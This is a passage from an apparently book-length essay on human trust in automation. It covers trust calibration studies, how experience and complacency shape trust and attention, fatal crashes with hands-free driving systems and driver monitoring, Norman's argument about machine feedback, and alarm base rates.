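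### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Asking people how much they trust a machine is a poor substitute for tracking their decisions, though it is easier. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it.

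How much people rely on a source depends on more than trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students trusted human experts more than AI and rated the experts' knowledge more highly, but relied more on AI. The students faced social barriers to asking the experts, which greater trust would not have removed.

Feedback may also change what people say about a system without changing what they do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes this failure from one in which feedback changes people's stated beliefs too little or not at all. A person who has learned that an AI is unreliable may need help applying that knowledge to the next decision, and more information about the AI's errors may not provide that help.

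Many questionnaires also measure the wrong thing. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that calibration is a relationship between trust and capability, but that much research records trust as a single overall rating. Such a rating can't show whether someone trusts the machine more in the cases it handles well.

Wischnewski and colleagues found weaknesses in all the common ways of measuring trust calibration. Most often, researchers check whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. People who rated their trust at 95 out of 100 for a system that was right 80 per cent of the time, and at 85 for one that was right 50 per cent, would pass this test while overtrusting both. Other researchers measure how closely changes in trust follow changes in reliability, but trust can change in the right direction and still change too much.

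A third method compares behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand images over to an automated aid. The researchers used the aid's reliability to calculate how many images a participant should hand over, and treated anything above that number as overtrust. But participants might hand over too many images just to save themselves work. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 studies that used behavioural measures of this kind, and no field studies among the 96.

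Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, proposed putting trust, reliance and capability on comparable numerical scales. They published a plan for a game, without results. In the game, players share a sorting task with a robot that can sort 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the pieces in time. Players choose how much of the work to give the robot and regularly rate their trust in it. The design could show whether someone has the right level of trust but fails to act on it.

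### Objections to trust as a design target

Some philosophers object that trust is the wrong word for an attitude to a machine. We feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but not when a shelf collapses, because we only relied on the shelf. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own and that trust between people and machines is not mutual, as it can be between people. They warn against assuming that findings about trust between people also apply to machines.

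Lee and See had some grounds for applying the idea of trust to machines, since people often treat machines socially and machines reflect their designers' intentions. They also had evidence that ratings of trust help explain how operators use automation. That is enough to justify studying the attitude, whatever it is called, though newer findings on AI advice suggest that its link with behaviour can be much weaker than in Lee's plant.

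A more practical objection is that designers who aim for trust may simply try to increase it. Wischnewski and colleagues found many healthcare papers that tried to raise trust regardless of what the system could do. Raees and Papangelis argue for measuring appropriate reliance directly, since trust ratings do not reveal it. They are right when the aim is to judge whether a design works. Measuring trust still helps explain why a design fails, because an operator who overtrusts a machine needs a different remedy from one who distrusts it but has no time to check.

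Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticise the aim of calibrating trust. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. We cannot judge whether taking the path was a good decision just from knowing that the hiker trusted an accurate recommendation.

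Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust makes sense for "small-world" problems, where the options, possible outcomes and goals are known. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or unknowable. There may then be no correct answer to judge the machine against, and its advice may even change what the person wants. Following the advice is also only one way to deal with uncertainty. A hiker in fog, for example, could wait for it to clear, turn back or ask someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people choose among such strategies and work out their goals, as well as recommend a path.

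One reply is that researchers only need to define trust and reliance more rigorously. Ziyang Guo and colleagues did this in 2024 by comparing people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of each outcome and updates probabilities correctly. Jessica Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that studies without such a standard cannot support strong claims about how well people decide. Benk and Sokol answer that these methods work only after someone has defined the problem, which is often the hardest part.

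The intervention rule has the same limitation, since it requires knowing the probability of error and how bad it would be to miss an error or to intervene needlessly. Calibrated trust remains a sensible aim in the many supervisory tasks that come close enough to meeting these requirements. For example, a stopped vehicle is either in the road or not, and a driver knows that hitting it would be much worse than braking unnecessarily.

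The objection is stronger for resilience, because it involves events that designers did not foresee. Stanislav Petrov had no reliable error rate for the Soviet warning system, and a more precise level of trust in it would not by itself have led him to question a reported attack of only five missiles.

Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply the idea of trust too widely, not that trust is irrelevant. They propose that people and AI systems explore and negotiate uncertainty together, but this approach is still untested. A hiker may have time for it, but it would take longer than a driver has when two seconds from a stopped vehicle.

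## How experience changes trust and attention

A driver two seconds from a stopped vehicle has no time to reconsider how much to trust the car. That trust comes from earlier trips, nearly all of them uneventful, which also affect whether the driver is watching the road. People learn much less from experience about a machine that rarely fails than about one that fails often and visibly.

### Counting successes and failures

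The simplest model of learning from experience is a running count. Suppose a driver wants to know a car's reliability, meaning the share of trips it completes without a failure. Before the first trip the driver has no evidence, so every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible. Statisticians call this starting point Beta(1,1). A Beta distribution is a curve showing how plausible each possible reliability is, and the two numbers in brackets set its shape. Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. The mean of the curve is the driver's best estimate:

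estimated reliability = (successes + 1) ÷ (trips + 2)

After 98 successes and no failures, the estimate is 99 ÷ 100, or 99 per cent.

Early experience matters most in this model. The first success raises the estimate from 50 to 67 per cent, while the 99th raises it by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A failure on the 99th trip lowers it only from 99 to 98 per cent, but the driver then needs another 99 successes to reverse the drop.

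People can react to failures more strongly than this. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) cites earlier research in which a few visible errors reduced trust in an algorithm by more than the evidence justified. Modellers can allow for this by giving successes and failures different weights. Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang did so in 2021, fitting the weights separately to each person's trust ratings. The last column of the table shows an invented person for whom each failure adds five to the second number instead of one.

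| Experience so far | Estimate with equal weights | Estimate if failures count five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 8 successes | 90% | 90% |
| 8 successes, then a failure | 82% | 60% |
| 98 successes | 99% | 99% |
| 98 successes, then a failure | 98% | 94% |

After the late failure, this person would need 495 more successes to return to 99 per cent. Such a large drop in trust is sensible if a sensor has come loose or an update has introduced a fault, because another failure is then more likely. It looks like an overreaction under the equal-weights model because that model assumes that the machine's reliability never changes.

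Both versions of the model also give the same result regardless of the order of successes and failures, but order affects human memory. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, model trust as a product of ordinary memory, in which recent and frequent experiences come to mind most easily. At their model's standard rate of forgetting, an experience from 100 minutes ago adds a tenth as much to a memory's strength as one from a minute ago.

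Researchers disagree about whether early or late failures harm trust more. *How Can I Trust You?*, a paper on drivers' reactions to failures, cites one study that found late failures worse and another that found early failures worse. A group of researchers attributed this conflict to differences in method. One of the studies measured trust with a questionnaire after the session, when a late failure would still have been fresh in people's minds.

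People can also overestimate or underestimate how reliable automation is. In an experiment that Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues report in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, 16 people searched aerial images for a target. They could use an automated pointer that appeared immediately but was right only 70 per cent of the time, or wait five seconds for one that was always right. On average they overestimated the automated pointer's reliability, and the memory model's estimate was also too high. This may be because the screen showed clues to when the pointer would fail, such as old data, and people who avoided it on those occasions would mostly have seen it succeed. But *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites studies in which people underestimated imperfect automation, perhaps because they had expected it to be flawless.

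### When evidence doesn't change beliefs

Biswas and colleagues directly compared people's beliefs with the Beta model. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then estimated the AI's future accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

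The more firmly someone holds a belief, the less one result should change it. The model expresses this firmness as a number of imagined past rounds. Someone who starts at 70 per cent, with a belief as firm as if it were based on 10 past rounds, should rise to 72.7 per cent after a success and fall to 63.6 per cent after a failure. On average, participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the model. In this example, they would have moved to about 71.4 or 66.8 per cent.

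This average, in which people update at half speed, describes few individual responses. *The Belief Update Gate*, which reanalyses the same data, found that 67.3 per cent of the changes in belief were exactly zero. When people did change their estimates, they moved nearly as far as the model prescribed. This does not show that they were good at updating, because leaving out the zeros necessarily makes people look more responsive.

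Someone can learn from a round and still give the same estimate. A person who is 95 per cent confident, again with the firmness of 10 rounds, should rise only to 95.5 after a success and might reasonably enter 95 again. After a failure, the same person should drop to 86, so rounding can't explain an unchanged answer. The reanalysis found that people were more likely to change their estimates when the result was further from what they expected, which is consistent with the model, but some participants gave the same estimate in all 30 rounds.

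Whether participants used the AI's answers depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. If someone's belief does not change after the AI fails, they will therefore probably keep relying on it as before.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. When participants finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher, they started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed from task to task. Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh, which seems too strict. Some carry-over can be reasonable, because a system that does one task well may be more likely to do another well. It becomes dangerous when the tasks have little in common, as when a student trusts an AI's travel advice because it corrected an essay well.

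### What a good record leaves out

Even a driver who counted perfectly would learn little about rare failures. Suppose a car fails on a proportion p of trips, independently each time. The chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians often look for the value of p that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

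(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be about 1 per cent after 300 trips without a failure. The Beta model estimates a rate of only 0.3 per cent from the same trips, but it also gives a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is above 1 per cent. A driver who remembers only the estimate overlooks this uncertainty.

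For serious failures, even a 1 per cent rate is far too high. A driver would need 300,000 trips without a failure to establish with the same confidence that a car fails on fewer than one trip in 100,000. At two trips a day, that would take about 400 years. A manufacturer can pool the records of many cars, but only if it finds out about their failures and the software stays much the same.

Averages hide a further problem. Suppose one trip in 1,000 meets a stopped vehicle, the car handles half of these encounters, and it never fails otherwise. Its overall reliability is then

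0.999 × 100% + 0.001 × 50% = 99.95%

But when there is a stopped vehicle ahead, the car has a 50 per cent chance of failing. A driver is unlikely to discover this from experience. After 300 trips, about 74 per cent of drivers would never have met a stopped vehicle, and 86 per cent would never have seen the car fail. Many drivers would first learn of this weakness when the car failed.

The remedy in principle is to keep a separate count for each kind of situation. After 300 good trips with no stopped vehicles, a driver's estimate for stopped vehicles would still be Beta(1,1), which represents complete ignorance. But the driver has to know that stopped vehicles need their own count, and ordinary trips give no sign of this.

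Drivers' experience with stopped vehicles can mislead them. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford wanted to avoid unnecessary sudden braking, because the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at high speeds and long distances.

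The restriction does not apply at lower speeds or to a vehicle that the sensors tracked before it stopped. After months of watching the car stop behind traffic, a driver could wrongly conclude that its cruise control would also slow down for a broken-down car on a fast road. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph restriction.

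### Why people stop checking

Complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has usually worked. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed.

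For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied. Some of the constant automation had low reliability, so a good record can't fully explain the difference. People may also stop checking a machine when its performance doesn't change.

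Participants who only had to monitor detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. This suggests that the problem was how people divided their attention among several tasks. In the vigilance studies Bainbridge cited, however, even people with a single task lost concentration within half an hour. The sessions here may have been too short, or the malfunctions too easy to see, for that to happen. Drivers are vulnerable to both problems, because a quiet motorway is dull and a phone or navigation screen is within reach.

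Experts also become complacent, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome this. The review links complacency to automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid did not flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

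An operator with several tasks can't watch everything, so it is reasonable to spend less time checking whatever rarely goes wrong. Complacency becomes a fault when the operator checks less than the possible harm justifies. For example, a driver can sensibly check the fuel gauge once an hour but needs to watch the road far more often.

Checking less also gives the operator worse evidence about the system. Suppose a car drifts briefly and harmlessly over a lane marking on 10 trips in 1,000. A driver who watches constantly sees all 10 drifts, but one who watches a fifth of the time sees about two and concludes that the car drifts much less often than it does. Because the car then seems more reliable, watching even less seems justified.

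People who look can still miss what they don't expect. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of driving and missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 per cent of the clips contained a hazard. In another study, where half the clips contained hazards, people judged 80 per cent of the clips correctly after watching for less than half a second. A driver who has not met a stopped vehicle in years is closer to the first situation, where hazards are rare.

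*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* measured how drivers handled a failure after several drives in which partial automation had worked reliably. Their trust rose a little in the early sessions and then levelled off. When the system failed at the end of the last drive, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after passing a speed limit sign and breaking the limit. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two other drivers hit the obstacle. We cannot tell from these figures alone how much the earlier drives contributed. But most of the drivers responded late after only a small rise in trust, so a designer who watched only for large increases in trust ratings could miss the danger.

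### The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise in hands-free mode on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. It was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid it. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol level was very high, which may be why he had stopped there.

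The road was straight and lit, and at that speed the Ford's driver would have had a clear view towards the Honda for about 12 seconds. Another driver had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda. But the Ford's driver was following directions on the navigation screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. He looked at the road for 0.4 seconds after each of the first two glances, and for 0.2 seconds just before the impact.

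The car had alerted the driver twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He must have looked up each time, because otherwise the car would have given stronger alerts, but within 3 seconds of the last alert he was looking at the screen again. The NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. He had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown that he understood BlueCruise, so unfamiliarity was not the problem. Overreliance is still an inference, because investigators never interviewed him, he told Ford that he had been paying attention, and drivers of ordinary cars also look at navigation screens for too long. It is plausible because he kept looking away despite two alerts, and many studies have found that drivers do more things unrelated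 to driving while partial automation is on.

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars on a motorway in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. One car had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

The Ford's combined camera and radar data first showed a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. The system's confidence in that detection was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required 5. Ford told investigators it would not have expected the braking systems of the time to respond to a stationary vehicle at night at such speeds.

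The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the state's legal limit of 0.08, and tests also found cannabis. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB blamed the crash on impairment and distraction, which it traced to overreliance on the automation and misuse of it, and listed speeding as a contributing factor.

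The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about complacency than the San Antonio crash because the driver had so much alcohol in her blood that she might well have crashed an ordinary car. Her speed mattered too, since she could see the stopped car for at most 5 seconds and would have had about 8 at the speed limit. Another car swerved out of her lane shortly before the crash and may have hidden the stopped vehicles until then.

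### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers try to counter complacency by monitoring drivers. An older method checks for slight turns of the wheel. When BlueCruise requires hands on the wheel, it gives its first warning after 15 seconds without steering input. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can defeat this method by placing objects on the wheel. A hand on the wheel also does not mean that the driver is watching the road. Drivers may also ignore the requirement to keep their hands on the wheel. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Florida that the NTSB investigated in 2017, the car's automation had been on for 37 minutes and had detected steering input from the driver for a total of 25 seconds.

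A camera pointed at the driver's face gives more direct information. Ford's system tracked the driver's head and eyes and issued its first alert when the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver did not look back, the alerts became more insistent, and eventually the car slowed to about 6 mph or stopped.

However, a 0.2-second glance at the road was normally enough to restart the five-second timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, spending 96 per cent of the time looking away. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car would travel 160 m each time the driver looked away. In San Antonio, the driver's brief glances kept restarting the timer, and the system recorded him as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash.

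The camera failed differently in Philadelphia, where the system recorded that the driver was looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen, because the phone was in his line of sight to the road and out of the camera's view.

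Designers can correct both faults. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, gives its top ratings only to cars with eye-tracking monitors. The monitors must alert drivers who look away for three seconds, and must detect repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The count of repeated glances resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for at least 14 of his last 30 seconds, which would have exceeded the 10-second limit unless he had looked at the road for two seconds between glances. The programme also requires monitors to detect a phone held at the top of the wheel.

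Even a monitor that met these requirements would have limits. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the driver had only 2.1 seconds to respond, so an alert after three seconds could come too late. Cameras can more easily record where a driver is looking than whether the driver has noticed anything, so a daydreaming driver may pass as attentive. Ford's monitor was not meant to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Drivers may also learn to avoid alerts without watching the road. The NTSB thought the Philadelphia driver probably held her phone where she did to avoid them.

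For these reasons, the NTSB prefers designs that keep drivers involved. It cites research on cars that share the steering with the driver, who can make small corrections without switching the automation off. These cars follow the centre of the lane less precisely, and their drivers pay more attention, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. This resembles the 1993 finding that people monitored automation better when its reliability varied. But the approach works only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and hands-free systems are marketed as making that unnecessary.

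### Crash rates under partial automation

Two crashes cannot show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall, because the same systems may prevent other crashes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Highway Loss Data Institute, two related organisations funded by American insurers, looked for evidence of this in crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars. In 2024 they reported little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking does prevent crashes, but it also works when a person is driving without partial automation.

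The finding could mean that partial automation has almost no effect on safety, or that it prevents some crashes while complacent drivers cause about as many others. Surveys and road studies make the second explanation plausible. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes of car, all three groups said they were more likely to do other things while partial automation was on. Between 12 and 52 per cent, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. In another study, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel received an initial warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average.

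Insurance claims usually show what equipment a car had, not whether it was on at the time of a crash, so a small benefit or harm on motorways could go undetected in data that cover all driving. The cars in the 2024 studies were also early models, and newer systems may perform differently.

Official crash reports do not settle the matter, because manufacturers can report only the crashes they hear about. American manufacturers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about serious crashes in which partial automation was on in the 30 seconds before the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB called.

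## What the machine tells its operator

When a machine corrects for a growing fault without giving any sign of it, the operator may discover the fault only when the machine can no longer compensate. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that this lack of feedback causes many of the accidents people blame on automation.

### Norman's argument

Norman's case rests on five premises:

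1. Automation does routine work well. Norman accepted that it saved fuel and had probably helped to make flying safer.
2. It cannot handle every abnormal situation, so people have to deal with the rest.
3. To do that, they must know what state the system is in.
4. A device that compensates for a fault keeps the system close to normal, so operators see little sign of trouble until the device reaches its limit.
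5. The same trouble occurs without automation when people fail to communicate, and it mostly disappears when a person does the machine's job and talks about it.

Someone could accept the first four premises and still blame automation, so the argument depends on the fifth. Norman supported that premise with a thought experiment and cases from aviation.

In a 1987 report to a voluntary safety scheme, an airline captain described a fuel leak at 35,000 feet. The second officer noticed that the level in one tank was dropping, although all three engines were drawing fuel from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. It was losing a large amount of fuel and was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been correcting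 for the imbalance by slowly turning the wheel, and neither pilot had noticed.

Norman asked readers to imagine a captain who hands over the flying to either an autopilot or a first officer. Both arrangements automate the job from the captain's point of view, but a first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The remark would be useful even if the first officer didn't know the cause. In the real case, the second officer could not explain the fuel reading, but mentioning it was enough to make the captain investigate.

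Norman used the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft landing on Cape Cod to show that silence can be dangerous even without automation. The captain had become incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack, and did not answer the first officer's calls. He rarely answered them anyway, so his silence did not alert the first officer. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, who was in a poor position to challenge him. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

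The Cape Cod crash and the United study show that this kind of failure can happen without automation. They also weaken the comparison with a first officer, because real colleagues do not always speak up or take over. Norman was comparing a good colleague with an uncommunicative machine. He planned a formal experiment, but his thought experiment alone cannot show how often a human crew would have caught the fault.

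### What the China Airlines crew knew

Norman's most dramatic case involves a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles in February 1985. In his account, the outer right engine slowly lost power and the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, which left the crew too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the captain regained control. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

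The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) shows that the crew knew the engine had a problem. The flight engineer saw that it was not responding to the throttle and told the captain it had flamed out. The crew tried to restart it and asked for permission to descend. Meanwhile, the autopilot was holding the aircraft level with control surfaces on the wings. It could not use the rudder, which pilots normally use to counter uneven thrust.

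The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. According to a summary of the inquiry published by the University of Bielefeld, he did not notice that the autopilot was already turning the control wheel as far left as it could. He then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and the aircraft rolled further right and entered cloud.

The crew therefore did not know how little correction the autopilot had left. An engine alarm would only have given them information they already had. This supports Norman's argument better than his own version of the accident does. The NTSB put more of the blame on the captain, citing his preoccupation with the engine, his failure to monitor his instruments and his over-reliance on the autopilot. But it also concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control.

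The turned wheel was in front of the pilots, so technically they had feedback. Norman saw how weak this cue was when he took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer had read the report of the original incident and still missed the wheel's position. One informal trial proves little, but it suggests designers cannot assume an operator will notice information just because it is visible.

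Norman thought designers neglected feedback partly because the automation works without it. An autopilot can hold an aircraft level without showing the crew how hard it is working, so a designer can meet that requirement without considering the crew.

### Less intelligent or more?

Norman concluded that automation had reached an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over a person's work but could not handle every abnormality or talk about what it was doing the way a colleague would. He recommended making it either less intelligent or more so.

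To see what each change would do, suppose a leak adds 100 pounds to an aircraft's imbalance every minute, and the crew notice nothing until the autopilot either stops compensating or reports the problem.

| Autopilot | Crew learn of the leak after | Imbalance at that point | Time left before the autopilot gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, copes with up to 4,000 lb | 40 minutes | 4,000 lb | None |
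| Silent, copes with up to 8,000 lb | 80 minutes | 8,000 lb | None |
| Silent, copes with up to 1,000 lb | 10 minutes | 1,000 lb | None |
| Copes with up to 4,000 lb, reports at 1,000 lb | 10 minutes | 1,000 lb | 30 minutes |

A more capable autopilot that gives no feedback postpones the handover and makes it harder. A weaker one leaves the crew a smaller problem, but they still have to take control without warning. A sudden handover can go badly even when the aircraft is flying normally at the time, as it did on Air France Flight 447. Removing automation would also give up the benefits in Norman's first premise.

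The autopilot that reports the leak early does best, and it needs very little intelligence. Norman's choice between less and more intelligence is therefore too stark, at least for faults that designers can foresee. He acknowledged that any competent programmer could write a monitor for fuel imbalance, but he was concerned about the next fault, which would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. To report that fault, a machine would have to interpret its readings and monitor its own performance, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build such a machine for the general case.

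Current AI models can describe an unfamiliar discrepancy in ordinary language, so the technical obstacle is smaller than it was. But a machine can report only what it detects. The autopilots in Norman's cases were making a correction that someone could measure. When a car's cameras miss another vehicle, the car makes no correction, and its software may have nothing unusual to report.

Making a machine more intelligent helps its operator only if it improves the machine's reports as well as its performance. Norman pointed out that a perfect machine would need no operator and so no feedback. But machines still fail, and Bainbridge warned that when failures are rarer, operators are less prepared to handle them.

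### Five kinds of feedback

State feedback is information about what a machine is doing now, what mode it is in, and how close it is to its limits. The China Airlines crew had some of this information but not how close the machine was to its limits, so the table lists that separately. The other kinds of feedback cover how sure the machine is, what it will do next, and whether it turned out to be right.

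| Feedback | Example in a car | When it arrives | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A light shows that automated steering is on | Continuously | Who is steering |
| Limits | A warning that glare is impairing a camera | Before a failure, if it works | When to take over, and which conditions to avoid |
| Confidence | An estimate that the lane is 70 per cent likely to be clear | With each judgement | Which judgements to check |
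| Intention | A screen shows a planned lane change | Before the action | Whether to stop it |
| Outcome | A report that the car braked for a shadow | After the event, if at all | How reliable the car is in such situations |

State feedback helps to prevent mode errors, but a driver can know that the automatic steering is on without knowing whether it can manage the next bend. Confidence feedback could help the driver judge that, if the figures are accurate. About 90 per cent of the judgements that a machine rates at 90 per cent confidence should be right. If only 70 per cent are, an operator who believes the figures will overtrust the machine.

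Intention feedback gives an operator on the loop a chance to prevent a mistake before it happens. Tesla introduced a version in November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). A live picture of the drive lets the driver see and control what the car is planning to do. This picture has the same weakness as the position plots on the Royal Majesty, because it comes from the system the driver is supposed to check. If the software has missed a stopped vehicle, the planned path will run straight through it. The screen would show a clear lane, so the driver would have to compare it with the road to spot the mismatch.

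Outcome feedback arrives too late to help with the event it describes, but operators need it to judge whether to trust the machine's other signals. Often they do not get it. For example, a driver who brakes because the car seems to be going too fast never learns whether it would have slowed down by itself. A cautious driver may therefore take over needlessly for years. Waiting longer before braking would teach the driver more about the car, but at greater risk.

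### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Feedback can also mislead an operator when it presents a command as if it were a result. The best-known example is the light for the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island in 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. Scharre counts the light among the equipment that malfunctioned, but it was correct, because the signal had been sent.

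A lift button similarly lights up when someone presses it, even if the lift has broken down. To show a valve's actual position, a designer has to put a sensor on the valve itself. The sensor may fail too, but if the display shows both the command and the measured position, operators can tell that something is wrong when the two disagree.

The light at Three Mile Island was added after the same valve had stuck open about a year earlier. It was meant to improve feedback, but it made the accident harder to understand. The operators believed the valve had closed and disregarded other signs that it was still open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

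The light explains only part of what the operators did. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they were worried about filling the system completely with water. The President's Commission concluded that the reactor core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve open. It blamed poor training and inadequate procedures as well as the control room.

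Better outcome feedback might have prevented the accident. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences. The reactor's manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants how operators should respond. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel.

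The operators at Three Mile Island also had too many signals to sort through. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell far behind events and at one point jammed.

### Why most alarms can be false

In the earlier example, only one alarm in 21 was real because faults were so rare. A general formula shows what would improve that figure. Let d be the share of faults an alarm detects, f the share of normal checks in which it sounds falsely, and p the probability of a fault in any one check. Then

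share of alarms that are real = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a less accurate alarm detects 90 per cent of faults, sounds falsely in 5 per cent of normal checks, and meets one fault in every 1,000 checks. The share of real alarms is

0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.04995) = 1.8%

Only about one alarm in 56 is real. If the system makes one check a minute, the operator hears about three false alarms an hour and a real one roughly every 18 or 19 hours.

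| Change | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| The alarm detects every fault | 2.0% |
| False alarms fall by half, to 2.5% of normal checks | 3.5% |
| Faults occur once in 100 checks | 15% |
| False alarms fall to 0.09% of normal checks | 50% |

Better detection barely makes an alarm more trustworthy, because nearly all the alarms come from normal checks, which far outnumber faults. The table also shows that if engineers test an alarm in a simulator with one fault in every 100 checks, it will seem more than eight times as trustworthy as it will be in service, where faults are rarer.

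Norman criticised alarms that sound whenever a reading crosses a single fixed threshold. A graded alarm gives the operator more information by separating strong signals from weak ones. In the example, 100,000 checks produce 90 real alarms and 4,995 false ones. If the strongest signals accounted for 60 of each, half of the strong alarms would be real, compared with 0.6 per cent of the weak ones. The operator could respond immediately to a strong alarm and look into a weak one when there was time.

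### False alarms and misses

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which in this narrow sense means assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, so the operator responds more slowly or switches the alarm off. Misses mainly reduce reliance, because an operator who knows the alarm can miss a fault has a reason to keep checking the instruments.

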